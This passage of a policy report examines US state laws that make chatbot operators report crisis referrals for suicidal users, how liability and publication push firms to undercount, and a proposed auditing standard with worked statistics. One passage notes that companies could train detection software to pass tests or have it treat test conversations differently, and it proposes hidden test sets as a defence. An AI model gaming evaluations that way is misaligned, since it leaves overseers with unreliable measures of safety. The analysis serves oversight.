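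| Court orders and legal fees | Both | Both; fees at the court's discretion | Both |
| State enforcement | None in the act itself | None in the act itself | Attorney general |

None of the three acts defines a "violation". The law firm Baker Botts warns that a court could count each session or even each message. If a user writes 40 messages about suicide in six sessions and never sees a referral, the minimum award in California or Oregon could be $1,000, $6,000 or $40,000, depending on whether the court counts one violation in total, one per session or one per message.

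After a death, actual damages would matter far more than these minimums. Washington's consumer act may help a bereaved family less than the table suggests. It covers injury to "business or property", which the state's supreme court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) excludes personal injury. But families can also sue under ordinary product liability law. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge let such a claim proceed before the parties settled, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

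An operator that missed one user would have a defence under SB 243, because the act requires it to maintain a protocol, not to detect everyone. How good the protocol must be is less clear. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which called the range of legally sufficient protocols "wide ranging and vague". A cautious lawyer would probably tell the operator to show the notice whenever in doubt, since none of the three acts penalises an unnecessary notice.

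The acts do much less to deter a false yearly total. A user who saw no referral may be able to show an injury, but an undercount posted on a website doesn't injure anyone in particular. In Oregon, this may mean that nobody can enforce the accuracy of the count under the act.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

Detection software creates records that plaintiffs' lawyers can demand. Adam Raine's family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the company did not intervene. If OpenAI had never scored the messages, the family would have had less evidence that the company could have known he was in danger.

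The same problem arose after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier because its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it had not told the police. The company was criticized partly because it had noticed the posts.

Legal liability gives operators a reason not to check the conversations that their software did not flag. If reviewers found 30 suicidal users among 100,000 unflagged users, the company would have a record suggesting that it missed about 300 in every million unflagged users. Engineers could use that record to improve the software, but a future plaintiff could also use it against the company.

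Some legal duties reward ignorance more directly. In California, SB 243's extra protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break, apply only to a user whom the operator "knows" to be a minor. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 child users. One estimates users' ages, identifies 80,000 of the children, and must then give those 80,000 the extra protections. The other never checks ages and can argue that it doesn't have to provide the protections to any of its users.

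Washington narrows this gap by also covering chatbots directed to minors. Oregon's standard is broader because it covers users whom the operator "has reason to believe" are minors, so ignoring obvious signs is not a safe defence. From 2027, phones and computers in California will also be able to send apps the user's age bracket. Assembly committee staff expect this to stop developers from ignoring signs that users are children.

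Penalties that depend on intent can have a similar effect. The June 2026 draft of Adam's Law, which legislators later amended, set civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that had studied a hazard and not fixed it would be easier to penalize for an intentional violation than one that had never studied it.

The duty to refer users to a crisis service applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not the operator notices. But a plaintiff has to prove what the user wrote and what the operator did about it, so an operator can still benefit from keeping few records.

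### When it pays to show a notice

A simple model can show how these pressures affect the count. Let *p* be the software's estimate of the probability that a user is in crisis. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm (showing a notice to someone who is not in crisis) and *M* the loss from a miss (showing no notice to someone who is).

If the operator shows the notice, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Showing the notice is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

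**refer when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The operator should then show the notice even to users who are very unlikely to be suicidal.

The operator's losses may differ from society's. A missed crisis can mean a death in a family, but it is an expense for the company only if someone finds out and sues. Suppose that one miss in 100,000 leads to a $5 million payout, so that each miss costs the company $50 on average, and that each needless notice costs it five cents by annoying customers. The ratio of the two costs is again 1,000 to one, but it would fall if lawsuits became rarer or cheaper.

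Publication adds a further cost. If executives expect every referral in the published total to make the company look more dangerous, they will attach some cost *R* to each one, whether or not the user was in crisis. The expected cost of showing a notice becomes (1 − *p*) × *F* + *R*, and the rule becomes:

**refer when *p* > (*F* + *R*) ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

A hypothetical service has a million users, of whom 2,000 are suicidal. Its software gives 2,000 users a 50 per cent probability of being suicidal, 10,000 users a 5 per cent probability, 60,000 users a 0.5 per cent probability, and everyone else about 0.02 per cent. These estimates are accurate on average, and each user sees at most one notice.

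| Perceived cost of each published referral | Threshold | Referrals reported | Suicidal users who see a notice | Suicidal users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 72,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 45 cents | 1% | 12,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| $4.95 | 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In an example where all the figures are invented, a perceived cost of 45 cents per referral cuts the published count by five-sixths and leaves 300 more suicidal users without a notice. The direction of the effect is real, though. If companies expect readers to treat referrals as harm, publishing the raw count encourages them to refer fewer people.

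The referral-accuracy figure in Colorado's draft rules could strengthen that incentive, because accuracy in the table rises from 2.5 per cent in the first row to 50 per cent in the last.

Publicity could also lead the operator to show the notice more often. If regulators or journalists treated a high count as a sign of diligence, *R* would be negative and the threshold would fall. If *R* exactly offset the harm of a false alarm, the threshold would reach zero and the operator would show the notice to everybody.

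An operator can also lower its count without ignoring suicidal users, by changing how often it shows a notice or what it counts as a notice. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators to agree on a standardised definition of "referral" before the 2027 reports. This would make a company's figures more consistent from year to year, but the people choosing the definition will also know which one gives a lower count.

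The count leaves out self-harm incidents involving products that the law exempts. Technology companies have been trying to get state chatbot rules written to exempt some of their key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

### Injuries missing from employers' logs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many US employers to keep a log of work injuries. Like chatbot operators, these employers compile figures that outsiders may use to judge them. A high injury rate can attract inspectors or keep a contractor from winning its next job.

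*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from an insurance scheme that covered the same workers. The logs contained 3.11 injuries per 100 workers and omitted another 10.90 per 100 that met OSHA's criteria. Companies where workers rated the commitment to safety as poor left out 81 per cent of eligible injuries, while those with better ratings left out 47 per cent. Someone who compared only the logs could easily have mistaken a careless company for a safe one.

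The gap extends beyond construction. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) matched the national survey, which relies on employers' logs, with other records in Michigan. They estimated that the national system missed up to 68 per cent of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses.

Asking workers reveals cases missing from paper records. In *Under-reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace*, Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers who did similar tasks at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent said that such a problem had made them lose time at work or restricted their duties. Interviews suggested that workers feared reprisals and that the companies' safety bonuses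 discouraged reporting.

OSHA's audits could miss such cases because inspectors did not always speak to workers, which the US Government Accountability Office (2009) criticised in *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process*. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed said that employers or workers had asked them to undertreat an injury in a way that would keep it out of the log.

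A chatbot operator has a similar conflict of interest, and an auditor who checked only its log of referral notices would make a similar mistake. The log would show whether the operator had counted its notices correctly, but not which suicidal users never received one. Nurses can be persuaded to leave an incident out of a report, whereas software records notices automatically. But the operator can legally reduce the count before anything is recorded, by choosing a different threshold for sending notices. Unlike nurses, chatbot users don't risk their jobs by reporting a problem, although they may have other reasons to keep quiet.

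### Drug reactions that nobody reports

Doctors can report suspected side effects of medicines to a national regulator, but they usually don't. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the reports with other evidence of how many reactions had occurred. The median estimate was that 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent.

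Because of that range, a regulator can't correct a total by applying one standard multiplier. If 82 per cent of reactions go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 reactions, but if 98 per cent go unreported, the same 100 reports represent 5,000.

In *Empirical Estimation of Under-Reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System*, Alatawi and Hansen (2017) estimated that reports on statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, captured far less than 1 per cent of cases of some reactions and about 44 per cent of cases of others.

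Fear of blame only partly explains under-reporting. In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed studies of health workers' attitudes. Ignorance, especially the belief that only severe reactions need reporting, was a factor in 95 per cent of the studies. Many health workers also hesitated to report reactions they only suspected.

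These findings apply poorly to referral notices because software logs them, so nobody has to remember to report an event or risk embarrassment by doing so. They apply much better to deaths and injuries, which an operator usually learns of from a relative or a doctor. That person may not know that a reporting channel exists or may doubt that the chatbot played a role.

### Too many reports about child exploitation

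US technology companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The duty begins when a company has actual knowledge of the material, but federal law does not require companies to search for it. In 2023, Facebook filed about 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267. Facebook scanned for known images on a huge scale and Apple mostly did not, so the gap in reports does not mean that Apple's products were safer for children by the same ratio.

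Companies that do look have good reason to err on the side of reporting, because they can be fined heavily for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much. For the Stanford report *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, the national center and law enforcement agencies. Police officers said they received more tips than they could investigate. Many tips lacked basic information about the suspect or concerned images that people had shared as jokes, and officers often couldn't tell which tips would lead them to a child in danger.

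The REPORT Act, which took effect in May 2024, raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest companies and added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the duty. Yet the number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of this fall came from a change in the unit being counted, because a new feature let companies bundle related tips about the same viral image into a single report. After undoing the bundling, the center counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024.

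Both problems could affect chatbot reporting. A company that searches hard for incidents will report more of them, just as hospitals that look harder for blood clots do, and penalizing companies only for misses encourages them to show needless notices. But a CyberTipline report is a request to investigate a particular case, whereas a chatbot operator files one yearly total. Hanson worries that too many false reports could overwhelm reporting systems. That could happen if states required a separate report on each user, but a yearly total is one number whether it includes ten needless referrals or 100,000. The needless notices would instead burden the users who see them, and perhaps the crisis lines.

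### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has a voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, that addresses the fear of punishment. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send it confidential accounts of safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing the accounts.

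A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for breaking the rules. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years, and it does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record the violation.

The system has received more than two million reports, many about mistakes that no inspector would have discovered. Its managers warn that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is, because people choose whether to report. Confidentiality can therefore produce better accounts of what went wrong without showing reliably how often incidents happen.

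A state could separate the body that receives reports from the body that punishes, as the aviation scheme does. Operators might tell a neutral research agency how many suicidal users their software failed to identify in tests if prosecutors and plaintiffs could not use the results against them. The protection should not extend to deaths or to hazards that a company knew about and left in place, as the aviation scheme excludes accidents and deliberate violations.

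The case for immunity is weaker for chatbot companies than for pilots. A pilot's mistake usually endangers the pilot as well as the passengers, and the fear of losing a licence can outweigh any personal benefit from reporting it. A company's executives face no physical risk from a faulty chatbot, and broad immunity could remove one of their main financial reasons to fix it. A reasonable compromise would be to protect only the test results and leave families free to sue with evidence from other sources.

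### What notices do to the people who see them

A needless notice may make a user who was only sad feel that the chatbot has labelled him as dangerous or is trying to end the conversation. If he avoids certain words next time, the software will have less to detect, and the published count will fall even though he feels no better.

The effect could be large. Suppose a user would mention suicide in five conversations over a year if she saw no notices. If she sees one notice in each of these conversations, and after each notice there is a 30 per cent chance that she never mentions the subject again, she would see about 2.8 notices on average instead of five (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴). If all users followed this pattern, the service's count would fall by about 45 per cent without any change in their suicidal thoughts.

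There is little direct evidence on whether crisis notices make chatbot users less likely to mention suicide later, and no published trial appears to have tested it. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, interviewed 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Some felt upset and rejected when safety features interrupted a conversation at a vulnerable moment. The sample was small and most participants had good experiences with chatbots, so the study can't show how common this reaction is.

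Research on therapy offers stronger evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts when they fear the consequences. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) studied 66 clients who had concealed such thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. A notice with a hotline number is a much milder consequence, so its effect is probably smaller. An alert to a parent is closer to what these clients feared. Adam's Law requires such alerts in some cases (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*), and some teenagers may respond by saying less.

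Repetition can also make people stop paying attention. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became about 30 per cent less likely to act on a computer reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Doctors at work differ from people in distress, but an operator that shows the same banner after every message should at least check whether users still read it.

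Improving a crisis referral notice can help more people without increasing an operator's referral count. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested one such improvement on Koko, an online peer-support service, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*. Software identified users who might be in crisis. Some received the usual referral, while others also answered a question about what might stop them from contacting a crisis service and saw a short reply to that concern. The second group was 23 per cent more likely to report using a crisis service.

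### Arguments over the duty to report

Industry groups' strongest objection is that disclosure can discourage honesty inside a company. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that making companies publish internal risk assessments "could chill candor and invite litigation". Evidence from workplaces and aviation supports the claim about candor. That is a reason to protect candid internal analyses, but not to keep basic totals secret, because a yearly count of notices reveals little about what engineers said to one another.

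TechNet also objected to private lawsuits. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), TechNet warns that an operator could be liable for a glitch that delays a routine reminder, and argues that a single enforcer, such as the attorney general, would be more consistent. Consistency is an advantage, especially while nobody knows what counts as one violation. The glitch example is weaker, because a plaintiff under SB 243 must show an injury, which a late reminder would rarely cause.

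A year later, TechNet opposed Adam's Law partly because reporting under SB 243 had not begun, so legislators had no evidence of whether that earlier law was working. A process measure such as the referral count could not provide that evidence, though waiting for evidence is often sensible.

Child-safety advocates argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported Adam's Law because it "creates a real system of accountability", and Common Sense Media backed both California acts. Their best argument is that parents and researchers cannot see most conversations, so without a legal duty to report, the public learns only what a company chooses to publish. A counterargument is that a poorly chosen number can make companies less careful. Advocates can respond by asking for better measures, including independent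 tests for missed cases, instead of dropping the disclosure requirement.

Clinicians' groups also supported SB 243. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, wrote that chatbots are "persuasive agents capable of influencing behavior in powerful ways" and should operate with transparency. This is a good reason to examine what chatbots say to vulnerable users, but a weaker reason to count referrals, which do not measure persuasion. California's psychiatrists had praised the bill for a count of suicidal ideation that legislators later removed, so their support is not clear evidence that clinicians favour the enacted measure.

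Privacy organisations are concerned that, as Hanson points out, detecting suicidal users conflicts with the principle of collecting as little sensitive data as possible. The usual reply is that operators must detect these users anyway to help them. That answers the objection to reporting a total, but not the objection to checking its accuracy, because reviewers can find missed cases only by reading conversations that the software classified as harmless.

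Oakland Privacy, a privacy group, supported Adam's Law on the condition that legislators amend it. It asked for audits every two years instead of every year, but also for the law to protect adults as well as children. Protecting adults would reduce an operator's incentive not to know a user's age, since the operator would owe everyone the same protections.

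## A reporting standard for comparable figures

As of early December 2026, no public body appears to have published a complete standard for reporting figures on suicidal chatbot users. Regulators and researchers have proposed parts of one, and a workable standard can use much of their work.

### What others have proposed

Colorado's draft rules come closest to such a standard. Besides the conversation total and the referral-accuracy figure, the Colorado Department of Law's August text would require operators to explain how they find cases that their protocols failed to detect, and to list the performance metrics they use "and their values over time". The department could also ask for the records behind any figure, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them. But each operator would choose its own metrics, and none would have to estimate how many suicidal users its software missed.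 One could report its software's sensitivity on a set of blunt test messages, and another the share of users who clicked on a hotline link.

The draft also contains a date error. The first report would be due by 1 July 2027, halfway through the calendar year it would cover. The department revised the draft in October and may have corrected this.

Rhode Island seems to be a sixth state to require a yearly count. According to Digital Health Insights, operators there will have to report the number of "safety protocol activations" to the attorney general. This is another unit of counting, and an ambiguous one, since an activation might mean a single notice or a whole conversation. Rhode Island's protocols also cover users who talk about harming others, so its totals may include people who are not suicidal.

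Researchers have given more thought to what the figures should measure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) starts from a "monitoring question" that fixes the population, the outcome and the period. Its example counts the conversations each year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This is a better measure than the number of notices that appeared, but the paper had only public incident reports to work from. After removing duplicates and entries that did not describe a particular person, it found one case in 2024 and three in 2025. Most of the matching reports concerned injuries, deaths and lawsuits, which are weak evidence of how chatbots reply in ordinary conversations. Only operators hold records that could show how chatbots reply in those conversations.

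*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that companies share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline cases that led to no harm, because these may reveal early warning signs. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, has fields for describing one incident at a time, so it would suit individual deaths better than yearly totals. CHART, a reporting guideline cited in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), covers research papers on chatbots' health advice, not company reports.

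According to Tobey and colleagues, three nonprofits are working on standards that companies could choose to adopt: Common Sense Media, the Partnership on AI and the Better Business Bureau. Saltz and Leibowicz find that there is still no clear agreement on metrics for suicide and self-harm, and call for shared definitions and benchmarks.

### Five measures

The standard proposed here has five measures. The accuracy check and the idea of tracking performance over time come from Colorado's draft, and the measure of replies covers a question much like the one in the classification framework. Like hospital registries, the standard counts people separately from events. The required estimate of missed cases, the grades of evidence for deaths and the specimen report are new proposals.

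| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected ideation | Users whom the software flagged and reviewers confirmed, by severity | Accounts active during the year | Users per 100,000 accounts | To show how many people in crisis the operator found |
| Referrals per detected user | Notices shown to those users | The same users | Notices per user | To separate the display rule from the number of people |
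| Missed cases | Estimated users who expressed suicidal thoughts but whom the software did not flag | All users who expressed such thoughts, found or missed | Percentage | To show how well the software detects |
| Quality of replies | Sampled replies that reviewers judged harmful, and those they judged appropriate | All sampled replies | Percentage | To show what the chatbot did |
| Deaths and serious injuries | Events known to the operator, by grade of evidence | None | Events | To prompt investigation |

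Three grades of severity are enough for a public report: a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide without stated intent, and stated intent or a plan. They condense the five steps of the Columbia scale. Each user counts once, at the most serious grade they reached during the year. Users who report self-injury without suicidal thoughts belong on a separate line, as do the users with eating disorders whom Washington's law covers.

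Reviewers would count a reply as harmful if it encouraged suicide or self-harm or gave harmful information, even if it also included a hotline number. An appropriate reply offers support, with or without a refusal. A bare refusal, or a reply that ignores what the user said, falls between the two. Operators should sample one reply per user so that a few people with very long chats do not dominate the sample.

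Deaths and injuries have no denominator because dividing them by the number of users would produce something that looks like a death rate. It would really depend on how many relatives had contacted the company. Each event would instead carry one of four grades:

- **Grade A:** an official record confirms the event, and the chat log includes a conversation about suicide or self-harm.
- **Grade B:** the log includes such a conversation, but the operator has only a report from a relative, clinician or other person.
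- **Grade C:** the operator knows of the event, but nobody has examined the log or the log no longer exists.
- **Grade D:** the operator has examined the log and found no such conversation.

Even grade A does not mean that the chatbot contributed. It tells a regulator which files are worth a proper causal review.

Colorado's draft has a reporting format that would work for these events, although it applies only to minors who encounter sexual content. Operators would report how many outside complaints they received, how many of those they found true, found untrue or had not yet decided, how many cases they discovered themselves, and how long they took to resolve the complaints. The draft has no equivalent for deaths.

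### A specimen report

The example below is for the hypothetical Service A, which has a million users, 2,000 of whom express suicidal thoughts during the year. Its software correctly flags 1,800 of them and wrongly flags another 998 users. Flagged users see an average of three notices each. The split by severity and the results for replies are invented.

| Service A, one calendar year | Count | Divided by | Result (95% range) |
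|---|---|---|---|
| Users with detected ideation | 1,800 | 1,000,000 active accounts | 180 per 100,000 |
| – wish to be dead | 700 | 1,000,000 active accounts | 70 per 100,000 |
| – active thoughts, no stated intent | 750 | 1,000,000 active accounts | 75 per 100,000 |
| – stated intent or plan | 350 | 1,000,000 active accounts | 35 per 100,000 |
| Notices shown to these users | 5,400 | 1,800 detected users | 3.0 per user |
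| Missed users (estimate) | 200 | 2,000 found or missed | 10% (8–14%) |
| Harmful replies | 12 | 1,000 sampled replies | 1.2% (0.6–2.1%) |
| Appropriate replies | 912 | 1,000 sampled replies | 91% (89–93%) |
| Known deaths and serious injuries | Fewer than 10 | – | Grades sent to the regulator |
| *All notices issued (the figure required by law)* | 8,394 | – | 64% went to confirmed users |

Service B has as many suicidal users as Service A but detects only 40 per cent of them and shows each detected user one notice. It would report 800 notices to the state against A's 8,394 and look more than ten times safer. Under the proposed standard, B would report 800 detected users and about 1,200 missed ones. Adding detected and missed users gives roughly 2,000 for each service, so a reader could see that both have about the same number of suicidal users and that B misses 60 per cent of its own.

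The line for deaths needs the most careful reading. At the national rate, about 140 in every million Americans die by suicide each year. If Service A knows of fewer than ten such deaths, it is almost certainly unaware of most suicides among its users, whatever caused them.

A full report would repeat the first six lines for adults and minors. It would also state where the users live.

### How to look for missed cases

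Missed cases are the hardest of the five measures to estimate, because only 200 of the 997,202 Service A users the software left unflagged are suicidal.

Suppose reviewers pick 3,000 unflagged users at random and find none who are suicidal. If the true share of missed users is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when *r* is 0.1 per cent, so the reviewers can't confidently rule out a rate that high. Under this "rule of three", the upper limit after finding no cases is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,000 missed users. Since the software found 1,800, its sensitivity could be as low as 1,800 ÷ 2,800, or 64 per cent.

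The sample is too small for cases this rare. It would contain 0.6 missed users on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. If reviewers found one, the estimate would be 332 instead of zero. To measure the true figure to within about 25%, they would have to read the conversations of more than 200,000 people.

Reviewers can do better by looking where missed cases are likely to be. Service A's software flags users who score 0.5 or more. Another 9,122 users score between 0.3 and 0.5, including 140 of the 200 missed users. If reviewers read 2,000 of these 9,122 users, they should find about 31 missed users. Each user reviewed represents 9,122 ÷ 2,000, or 4.56, users in the group, a multiplier statisticians call a weight. The estimate for this group is 31 × 4.56, or about 141 missed users.

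That leaves 988,080 users with scores below 0.3. If reviewers spent their remaining 1,000 readings on a random sample of this group and found no cases, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be nearly 3,000 missed users. That limit is higher than the simple sample's because fewer readings would cover almost as many people. Reviewing more high-scoring users improves the estimate for them but can't rule out a large number of missed cases among low-scoring users.

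An auditor can get round this by using a second detection model, built differently from the first and set to flag people much more readily. The auditor randomly selects 100,000 low-scoring users and runs the second model on them. Reviewers then check the 1,000 users it ranks highest. The table assumes that the second model picks out every missed case in the 100,000.

| Unflagged users | Number | Read by people | Missed cases found | Weight | Estimated missed |
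|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.3 to 0.5 | 9,122 | 2,000 | 31 | 4.56 | 141 |
| Score below 0.3 | 988,080 | 1,000, chosen by the second model from a random 100,000 | 6 | 9.88 | 59 |
| Total | 997,202 | 3,000 | 37 | – | 200 |

People still read 3,000 users' conversations, but the 95 per cent range is now about 150 to 290 missed users, which puts the software's sensitivity between 86 and 92 per cent. The range depends on the second model. If that model caught only half of the missed cases it was looking for, the true total would be nearer 260, and sensitivity about 87 per cent. A much worse second model, or one that misses the same kinds of cases as the first, could leave hundreds of users undetected. The auditor can check the second model by adding conversations with known answers to the 100,000, and by reading the conversations of some users whom neither model flagged.

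Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of the 1,000 low-scoring users as suicidal, they would add five false cases to the six real ones. Each case carries a weight of nearly ten, so the five false ones would raise the estimate by about 49. Two more clinicians should therefore read every apparent missed case. With about 40 such cases, this would take them a day or two.

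Clinicians will still disagree about some users, and a company could dispute any figure by disputing the labels. The best answer is to have two clinicians label each case independently, have a third settle differences, and publish how often the first two agreed. Most arguments will probably be about passive remarks, such as a wish not to wake up. The standard lists these on a separate line, so a reader who doubts that they are suicidal ideation can leave out Service A's 700 such users and use the other 1,100.

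### One test for every service

An audit measures how software performs on a company's own users. If Service A misses 10 per cent of its suicidal users and a homework tutor misses 30 per cent, the tutor's software may be worse, or its users may express themselves more indirectly. Running the same test conversations through both would help distinguish these explanations.

To test detection, every operator's software would score the same fixed transcripts. A reasonable set might have 1,000 conversations with suicidal thoughts of all three grades, and 10,000 without, including fiction, jokes, grief and worry about a friend. The second group must be large because good software makes few errors on it. Software with a specificity of 99.9 per cent would wrongly flag about ten of the 10,000, and chance alone could make that five or eighteen. Many of the transcripts should be long. Saltz and Leibowicz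 report that chatbots may handle single crisis messages accurately but perform poorly in conversations with many turns, which are closer to real use.

Fixed transcripts are unsuitable for testing a chatbot's replies because they already contain another chatbot's half of the conversation. Instead, a simulated user has to talk to each chatbot and respond to what it says. VERA-MH, the open-source evaluation that Spring Health's clinicians helped to check, already does this and could be a starting point.

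Companies could train their software to pass the test. Exam boards have the same problem with coaching, and one of their remedies would work here. A neutral body would publish half of the test, keep the other half secret, and replace part of the secret half each year. If a company's software found 95 per cent of suicidal users in the published transcripts but only 80 per cent in the secret ones, the gap would suggest that it had been trained to the test. The neutral body could use the transcripts kept from the previous year to check whether the new ones are harder. It should also run the test through ordinary accounts, so that software can't easily treat test conversations differently, and afterwards give the company a list of those accounts to remove from its yearly figures.

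A company could still do well on the test and badly with real users, for example if its users write in a language the test does not cover. So the test supplements the audit, and a large gap between the two results deserves investigation.

According to the text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law already requires operators to cite the public benchmarks they consulted when assessing a new chatbot's risks to children, and to explain why if they used no other tests. But operators choose the benchmarks, so two of them may have no tests in common.

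### Keeping one year comparable with the next

When a company replaces its detection software, its figures from before and after are not directly comparable. Health statisticians know this problem from changes to the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that hospitals and registrars use for illnesses, injuries and causes of death.

American hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015, which changed how they record self-harm in at least two ways. Coders who did not know whether an injury was deliberate used to record the intent as undetermined, but under the new guidelines they record an accident unless the file includes a note that nobody could determine the intent. The intent behind a poisoning used to need a second code, which staff could leave off, but the new poisoning codes include it.

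Reviewers of patients' files confirmed 59 per cent of the suicide attempts coded under the old system and 85 per cent of those coded under the new one. At those rates, a hospital that recorded 1,000 attempts under each system would have had about 590 real attempts before the change and 850 after it, a rise of 44 per cent even though the recorded total stayed the same.

The transition was easier for death statistics. Before the United States adopted the tenth revision for death certificates in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics coded 1996 deaths under both the old and new rules. The new rules hardly changed the number of suicides, but they reduced the number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia by about 30 per cent. Anyone studying a trend across 1999 could then correct for the difference.

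Chatbot operators can do the same much more cheaply by running old and new software on the same conversations for a month. Suppose that in December, Service A's old software finds 160 suicidal users and its new software finds 176, a ratio of 1.10. If the new software finds 2,200 users the next year, the comparable figure is 2,200 ÷ 1.10, or 2,000. That is 11 per cent more than the 1,800 found the year before. Without the adjustment, the rise would be 22 per cent.

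A month's overlap gives only a rough ratio. Suppose both versions found 150 of these users, the old one alone found another 10, and the new one alone found another 26. The true ratio could then plausibly be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.17, and the comparable figure from about 1,870 to 2,140. A large service could narrow these ranges by including more users, and a small one could use a longer overlap.

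Operators should also publish a dated log of every change to the model, its instructions, the threshold, the display rule and the case definition. An entry might record that on 14 March the company lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and that weekly flags rose from 54 to 230 on the same conversations. Under Adam's Law, operators must reassess the risks to children before they release a "substantial modification" of a chatbot. Those modifications would belong in the log, but a new threshold can also change the count severalfold without anyone considering it a new release.

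### Privacy and cost

Publishing small counts can identify people. If a local newspaper has reported a young man's suicide and a little-known app then publishes one grade A death for the same state and year, his neighbours may conclude that he had discussed suicide with the app's chatbot. For similar reasons, the CDC withholds state and county counts of one to nine from its public database of deaths, and the specimen report follows that practice.

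Withholding a number doesn't always hide it. Suppose Service A reports that 23 minors stated an intent or plan and that 19 of them were 16 or 17, but leaves the line for younger minors blank. Anyone can work out that there were four. To prevent this, the company has to withhold a second figure or merge the age groups. Colorado's draft bars personal information from the report but sets no minimum count for publishing a figure.

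With this protection, however, an operator with nine known deaths looks the same as one with a single death. Operators should therefore send exact figures to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator should publish a combined total for all companies.

The audit raises a harder privacy question because clinicians would read the private conversations of about 3,000 people whom the software classified as safe. Removing names helps only partly, since Hanson points out that people's distinctive phrasing can identify them. Auditors should read the conversations on the company's own systems, see only as much as they need, and take away only the labels. Hanson also notes that laws such as Vermont's H 814 let people withhold or revoke consent to the use of sensitive data. If those who refuse are more often suicidal, the audit would understate the number of missed users. A statute could authorise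 a small yearly sample and require companies to tell users about it. Some users will still object and perhaps say less to the chatbot, but without such a sample nobody can know whether the software misses 10 per cent or 60 per cent of suicidal users.

The cost to a large company would be modest. Service A's reviewers would read the conversations of 2,798 flagged and 3,000 unflagged users, plus 1,000 sampled replies. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, this would cost about $68,000 a year, excluding second opinions and legal advice. The time and hourly rate are guesses, and official estimates are scarce. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. A trial with two or three companies would provide a better estimate.

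The full audit would be expensive for a small operator and would reveal little. An app with 20,000 users and the same rate of suicidal thoughts would have about 40 suicidal users a year and would miss four of them. Such companies could publish their notices and active accounts, take the shared test, and leave the audit to larger services. The dividing line should depend on the number of users, not revenue, because a free app can have millions of users and hardly any income. Colorado's tiers of monthly active users would work well enough.

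### What California's audits could supply

SB 243 lost its independent audit requirement before it became law, but Adam's Law requires such audits for chatbots that children may use. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that comes later. Further audits are due every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children.

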